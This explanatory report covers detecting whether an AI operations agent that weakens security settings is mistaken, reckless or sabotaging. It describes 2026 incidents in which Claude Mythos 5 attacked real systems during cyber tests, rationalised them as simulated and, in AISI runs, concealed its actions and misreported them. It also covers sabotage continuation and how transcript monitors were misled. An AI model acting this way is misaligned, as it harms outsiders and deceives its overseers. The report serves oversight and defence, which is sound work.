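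None of these studies tested reviews of firewall rules or permissions. The nearest evidence comes from programming. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a reviewer who starts from the same vague instructions as the agent may misread them in the same way.

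Combining versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit across twelve models and 224 problems. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

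Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI should replace human code reviewers, accepts that a model family may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to create. It recommends using several reviewing agents, possibly based on different models. For security settings, a company can also add a check with quite different weaknesses, such as a solver. A solver won't miss an address range just because it looks normal.

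### Human reviewers and penetration tests

People also miss a great deal, as the credentials left in agents' pull requests showed. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues ran an earlier experiment on manual review, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013). According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), they concluded that several people need to inspect a piece of code to find a vulnerability, which could make manual review expensive and impractical.

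What reviewers find depends partly on their instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review code that contained vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code. A company should therefore hold a separate security review rather than rely on engineers to notice security problems while they check whether a change works.

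AI can help human reviewers as well as replace them. The policy summaries that Vatsa and colleagues tested seem promising for a yearly review, when the list of differences may be long.

A company can also commission a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into its systems. The testers and the company agree in advance on what the testers may do, a practice that Charnock and colleagues cite as a model for reviews of AI developers. A test can show that several minor weaknesses together let an attacker reach the customer records, even if nobody had recorded the facts needed for an attack graph. Afterwards, the company can check whether its logs captured what the testers did.

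Failure to break in is weaker evidence, because testers have limited time. They may also stop looking for other routes once they have found one. Unless the bicycle company asks them to check, they have no particular reason to notice that it now deletes its logs after 30 days. A penetration test therefore works best alongside a full reading of the settings.

### Cost and the review interval

More frequent reviews cost more but leave weak settings in place for less time. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* treats the schedule as a balance between these costs. In a simple version, c is the cost of a review, r the number of weakening changes per month, h the expected monthly loss from each weak setting, and T the number of months between reviews. A setting stays weak for T/2 months on average, so:

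```
Cost per month = c/T + r × h × T/2
Best interval  = √(2c / (r × h))
```

If a review costs $3,000 and the agent makes four weakening changes a month, each costing $100 a month, the best interval between reviews is about 3.9 months. Cutting the price of a review to a quarter would halve that interval, which is a good argument for using AI reviewers for routine checks.

If each review misses a random 20% of weak settings, those settings last on average three quarters of the interval between reviews instead of half, and the best interval falls to about 3.2 months. But a reviewer with a fixed blind spot misses the same settings every time, so more frequent reviews by the same reviewer won't find them. The company would do better to spend the money on a different reviewer.

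Thorough reviews can cost far more than this. Charnock and colleagues describe an investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, that grew from two planned days on site to six. The AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million messages cost roughly $400,000. A small company's review would be much simpler, but it could also expand quickly once reviewers find something.

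The formula also assumes that each weak setting does harm separately. At the bicycle company, four changes opened a path to the customer records in 27 days, so a review every 3.9 months could easily have come too late. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding reviews after events such as a serious incident, a large increase in an AI model's abilities or a change to an agent's permissions. The company could also hold a review whenever its attack graph shows that one more change would open a path.

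## Telling an honest mistake from sabotage

A reviewer who finds twelve weak settings made by one agent can correct them all without knowing why the agent made them. But to decide whether to keep using the agent, the company needs some idea of whether the settings were honest mistakes or sabotage.

### What a count of weak settings shows

Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is a saboteur. Honest agents weaken security in 2% of their changes, and saboteurs in only 6%, because they have to do mostly good work to avoid attention. A saboteur's change is then three times as likely to weaken security as an honest agent's, so seeing one weakening change raises the probability that the agent is a saboteur from 0.1% to about 0.3%. That is little reason to suspect the agent.

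A longer record can tell the company more. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the agent is a saboteur, divided by its probability if the agent is honest. Each weakening change multiplies the ratio by 0.06/0.02, or 3, and each harmless change multiplies it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. For an agent with 12 weakening changes among 200:

```
Likelihood ratio        = 3^12 × (0.94/0.98)^188 = about 210
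Odds of sabotage        = 210 × 1/999            = about 0.21
Probability of sabotage = 0.21/1.21              = about 17%
```

An honest agent would average four weakening changes in 200. This one made three times as many, and it is still probably honest.

Now suppose the agent had unusually hard tasks, on which honest agents weaken security in 4% of changes:

```
Likelihood ratio        = 1.5^12 × (0.94/0.96)^188 = about 2.5
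Probability of sabotage = about 0.25%
```

Doubling the assumed error rate for honest agents from 2% to 4% makes the same record about 85 times weaker as evidence of sabotage. The company therefore needs to know how often honest agents make mistakes on comparable work, but published error rates vary too widely to provide a reliable figure. If it considers 2% and 4% equally likely, the probability of sabotage is about 0.5%. This is much closer to the result for 4% than to the result for 2%, because an honest agent is much more likely to make twelve mistakes at the higher rate.

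The calculation also treats the changes as independent, but insecure steps tend to cluster, so twelve weak settings from three difficult tasks are closer to three pieces of evidence than to twelve. The 6% is a guess. A saboteur might weaken security no more often than an honest agent but choose more damaging settings, and then the count would not help tell the two apart.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is harder to interpret when the agents all run on the same model. They probably share its dispositions, so either nearly all of them are saboteurs or nearly none are. The company can then pool their records, but pooling also magnifies any error in the estimated honest rate. If two copies each had a record of 12 in 200, the probability of sabotage would be 98% with an honest rate of 2%, but only 0.6% with an honest rate of 4%.

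### Anthropic's assessment of its models

An agent's behavior can reveal more about intent than a count. The most detailed public example is the assessment Anthropic published in September 2026, after Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The investigators faced the same question about intent, although this wasn't a case of gradual weakening, since the models were attacking systems on purpose, as the tests required.

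In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those machines leaked to get into a security company's database.

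In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. By September, it had withdrawn that explanation. It wrote that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said it believed.

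Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. The search turned up no other case as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. Researchers studied three of those four in depth by reading the models' written reasoning, pausing the recorded runs to ask questions, examining the models' internal activity, and replaying key moments after editing the evidence the models could see.

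They concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of output from the incident by itself, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize the evidence, but mostly didn't while trying to finish the task.

Anthropic also judged the model reckless, meaning willing to keep working on its task even when that could cause harm. In one experiment, researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to uploading the package. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went beyond the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. Telling it outright that the site was on the public internet stopped it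 from uploading the package there, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, in 23% after researchers added a notice forbidding access, and in none after an explicit instruction from the operator. An unreleased research model stopped by itself when it recognized a real company's name, but in only 5.5% of replays. When researchers let it abandon the task without penalty, it always did so soon after its original target had shut down. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work.

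This suggests that the models' behaviour was aimed more at finishing their tasks than at harming anyone. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents, and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. It still called the behaviour misaligned, because a well-behaved model would have weighed the evidence fairly and stopped.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read the answer. Anthropic considers the effect modest, but it makes the finding about concealment less reassuring. It suggests that a model can leave its actions unhidden and still not be fully candid about them.

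Anthropic was investigating its own product, although its conclusions were unflattering, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

A company's operations agent may weaken security out of indifference, as well as by honest mistake or sabotage. An agent that switches off a security program because the program blocks a backup may mean no harm but not care much whether it causes any.

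### Concealment and false reports

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also found concealment when it tested the same model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

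In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake while it was swapping in a new version of the malicious code. An agent's claim that it made an honest mistake is therefore poor evidence that it did.

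The two investigations don't necessarily contradict each other. In Anthropic's incidents, no one intervened while the models worked, so the models had less reason to hide anything. A company that finds no concealment should ask whether anyone had challenged the agent.

AISI also identified causes unrelated to the agent's intent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, either. These causes don't fully explain the behavior, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

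Evidence of deliberate sabotage is rarer and comes from tests designed to look for it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as coding assistants on safety research. AISI later tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and frequently tried to disguise what it was doing, while Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage.

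A false report is stronger evidence of sabotage than a weak setting, since an honest agent has little reason to misdescribe its work. But agents also write careless summaries and can lose details when they condense their notes during a long task. The company can check whether the agent misreports weakening changes more often than other changes. Suppose an agent's monthly summary normally leaves out 10% of its changes. If the agent made twelve weakening changes, leaving out one would be unremarkable, but it would leave out five or more by chance only 0.4% of the time. The company should still check whether the agent routinely skips harmless firewall changes too, since that habit could be an innocent explanation.

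The company can add such a report to the earlier calculation. If a saboteur is ten times as likely as an honest agent to file one, the probability of sabotage rises from 17% to about 68%. With the higher honest error rate, it rises from 0.25% to about 2.4%. Both results assume that the report is independent of the earlier evidence. It would not be independent if a hard task led the agent both to make the error and to summarize its work badly.

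### Patterns in the agent's work

Honest agents probably tend to loosen settings too, so a record of twelve loosened settings and none tightened is weak evidence of intent to sabotage. One-sidedness in the agent's reasoning is stronger evidence.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the person they had targeted was real. In one, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026. All 15 supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and so that the attack was acceptable. A model that was merely bad at weighing evidence should also have made some invalid arguments that the person was real.

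Still, one-sided errors don't require a motive. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Similarly, an operations agent trained mostly on test systems might underestimate the danger of an open port because it assumes it is working on another test system.

Another pattern is changes that fit together. Suppose 10% of the settings an agent could change lie on a path to the customer records. If the agent's twelve weakening changes were spread at random, six or more would fall on such a path about once in 1,800 cases. But agents tend to change the settings that their tasks involve. If half of this agent's work concerns the customer database, and half of its changes can be expected to fall on such a path, six or more would do so 61% of the time. As with the error rate, the company has to compare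 the agent with others doing similar work.

An agent can innocently repeat a mistake after being corrected because the correction has lost its effect, even though a repeat looks worse than a first mistake. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. A week after an engineer corrects an agent, the correction may no longer be in its context, so the company should add corrections to the agent's permanent instructions before drawing conclusions from a repeat.

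Sometimes an agent goes wrong even though the correction is still in its notes. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes that Mythos 5 carried over from earlier in its task, adding 16 clarifications about the target and a new section with an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays. The new section partly conflicted with the rest of the notes, which described the attack as under way, but a careful agent would have stopped to resolve the conflict.

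An agent's stated reasons can inform or mislead a reviewer. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. But hiding the reasoning isn't always better. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it caused. A reviewer could judge the change first, then read the explanation and note whether it alters the verdict.

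Asking the agent directly has similar problems. When Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, six often continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. An agent asked whether a firewall change is safe may likewise give a sensible answer and still make an unsafe change.

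### Running the same task again

A company can put an AI agent back in the same situation many times, which it can't do with an employee. Suppose the bicycle company copies its system as it was on 3 June, removes the real customer data, and gives the contractor's problem to its own agent and two other models, twenty times each. If all three usually open the firewall to 65,536 addresses, the cause is probably the task or the instructions. If only the company's agent does, the cause is more likely that model's ability or disposition.

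Anthropic ran a comparison like this, starting each replay from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its replays, while Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back in all of theirs, so it was possible to handle the situation well.

The company can check whether an agent's mistakes come from a lack of ability or from its disposition by testing whether weaker models make fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable models from the same developer, so a lack of ability doesn't explain those arguments. They suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that let it complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data.

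Eight models were also tested on 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in at most 8%. Some of the low figures are hard to interpret because models may behave better when they suspect a test. The newer Anthropic models identified the exercise as an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which may partly explain their lower rates. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it may behave differently on a real system.

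An agent can also behave well only because it couldn't do harm. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason they wrote in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. The other models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. An operations agent may have a clean record because it had too few permissions to do damage, so the company shouldn't treat that record as a reason to give it more permissions.

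### What interpretability tools can add

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity, so they don't depend entirely on what the model writes. This activity includes activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in words. One part turns an activation into a description, and a second part is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two parts together, and descriptions that preserve more information score better.

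The tool can detect things that a model doesn't write down. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, it found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning.

Anthropic used the same tool on the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those (19%) the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The model also said in 2,430 answers to questions that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated, and the tool described 103 of those answers as rationalizations.

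Anthropic treats both results as weak evidence. The tool can make things up, and its descriptions are ambiguous. For example, "building a justification for continuing" might mean the model was deceiving itself or others, or it might just summarize an answer that argued for continuing.

As of late 2026, these tools can strengthen a suspicion or give investigators a reason to reread part of a transcript, but they can't establish intent by themselves. Most companies also can't use them, because a business that uses a model through its developer's service normally can't see the activations and would have to ask the developer to investigate.

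### The comparison with human insiders

Organizations have for decades had to tell honest mistakes from sabotage by their own staff. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT security research program, examined 49 cases in which employees, contractors or former staff had sabotaged computer systems. Most of the saboteurs had a grievance, usually after a dismissal, a dispute or another bad experience at work, and most had already worried other people with their behavior.

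Those signs are less useful for predicting sabotage than they sound, because the researchers worked backward from known saboteurs, and many people with a grievance never sabotage anything. CERT researchers have also studied insiders who cause harm through carelessness or error. The damage alone often doesn't show whether an insider acted deliberately, and the same is true of AI agents.

An AI agent has no career, so the usual human motives for sabotage, such as resentment over losing a job, are little help in judging its actions. In the 2026 incidents, the apparent motive was to finish the assigned task, which is also an honest agent's motive. The closest equivalent to an employee's troubled work history is what the developer knows about the model's training and its behaviour elsewhere.

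Shutting down an agent and starting another copy of the same model with the same instructions probably changes nothing, whereas a company that dismisses a dishonest administrator replaces them with a different person.

### Whether the company needs to know

Some security engineers would argue that the company should fix the settings before investigating the agent's intent. It has to narrow the firewall range and resume the patch job whatever the agent was trying to do, and attackers could exploit the weak settings during an investigation, which can take weeks. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic took about six weeks to replace its first explanation with a better one.

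The case for investigating intent is that the right treatment of the agent depends on it, and so does the amount of past work the company has to check:

| Explanation | What to do with the agent | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Give it clearer instructions and narrower permissions | The rest of the same task, and similar tasks |
| Recklessness | Restrict it until the developer has retrained the model | Every task on which a security rule got in its way |
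| Sabotage | Withdraw every copy | Everything that any copy could have changed |

Retraining can help with recklessness. Anthropic compared the final Mythos 5 with a version given more training exercises on appropriate boundaries, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the final model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, and the version with more exercises averaged about 2.8. Nobody has shown that this would fix a model that was deliberately deceiving its developer. Such a model might learn to behave well only in training.

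The twelve settings the reviewer found need the same repair whether the agent made honest mistakes or sabotaged them. Intent matters for the changes nobody has found yet, because an honest agent's other mistakes are probably similar to the known ones, while a saboteur may have hidden its most damaging change somewhere else. The company should therefore correct the known settings at once, save the evidence, and reduce the agent's permissions during the investigation. What it learns about intent then determines how far it searches and whether it restores the agent's permissions.

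It doesn't need certainty for either decision. Suppose that leaving a saboteur in place would cost $2 million. Withdrawing the agent costs $20,000 and prevents the whole loss. Limiting it to proposing changes costs $2,000 and prevents half. The average loss that each measure prevents depends on the probability of sabotage:

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented at 17% | Loss prevented at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
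| Withdraw the agent | $20,000 | $340,000 | $5,000 |
| Limit it to proposals | $2,000 | $170,000 | $2,500 |

If the probability of sabotage is 17%, the company should withdraw the agent, even though it is probably honest. Withdrawal costs more than it saves when the probability is 0.25%, but limiting the agent is still worthwhile by a small margin.

A false accusation of sabotage can do harm beyond the price of replacing the agent. The new agent may make more mistakes, and the company will have no record by which to judge it. Blaming the agent can also hide a fault in the task it was given. If the cause was a prompt that wrongly made the task look impossible, as some of AISI's prompts did, the next agent will get the same prompt. The company should therefore fix the instructions as well as investigate the agent.

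A reviewer who considers weak settings one at a time may excuse a pattern by accident, because each setting has an innocent explanation. Anthropic made a mistake of this kind before it released Mythos 5. It had trained one version with some early exercises on boundaries and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

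A company can excuse almost any agent's record by deciding afterwards that the tasks must have been hard. To prevent this, it should use other agents' work to estimate the honest error rate for each kind of task before it looks at the suspected agent's record. It should also write down in advance how probable sabotage would have to be for it to limit or withdraw an agent.
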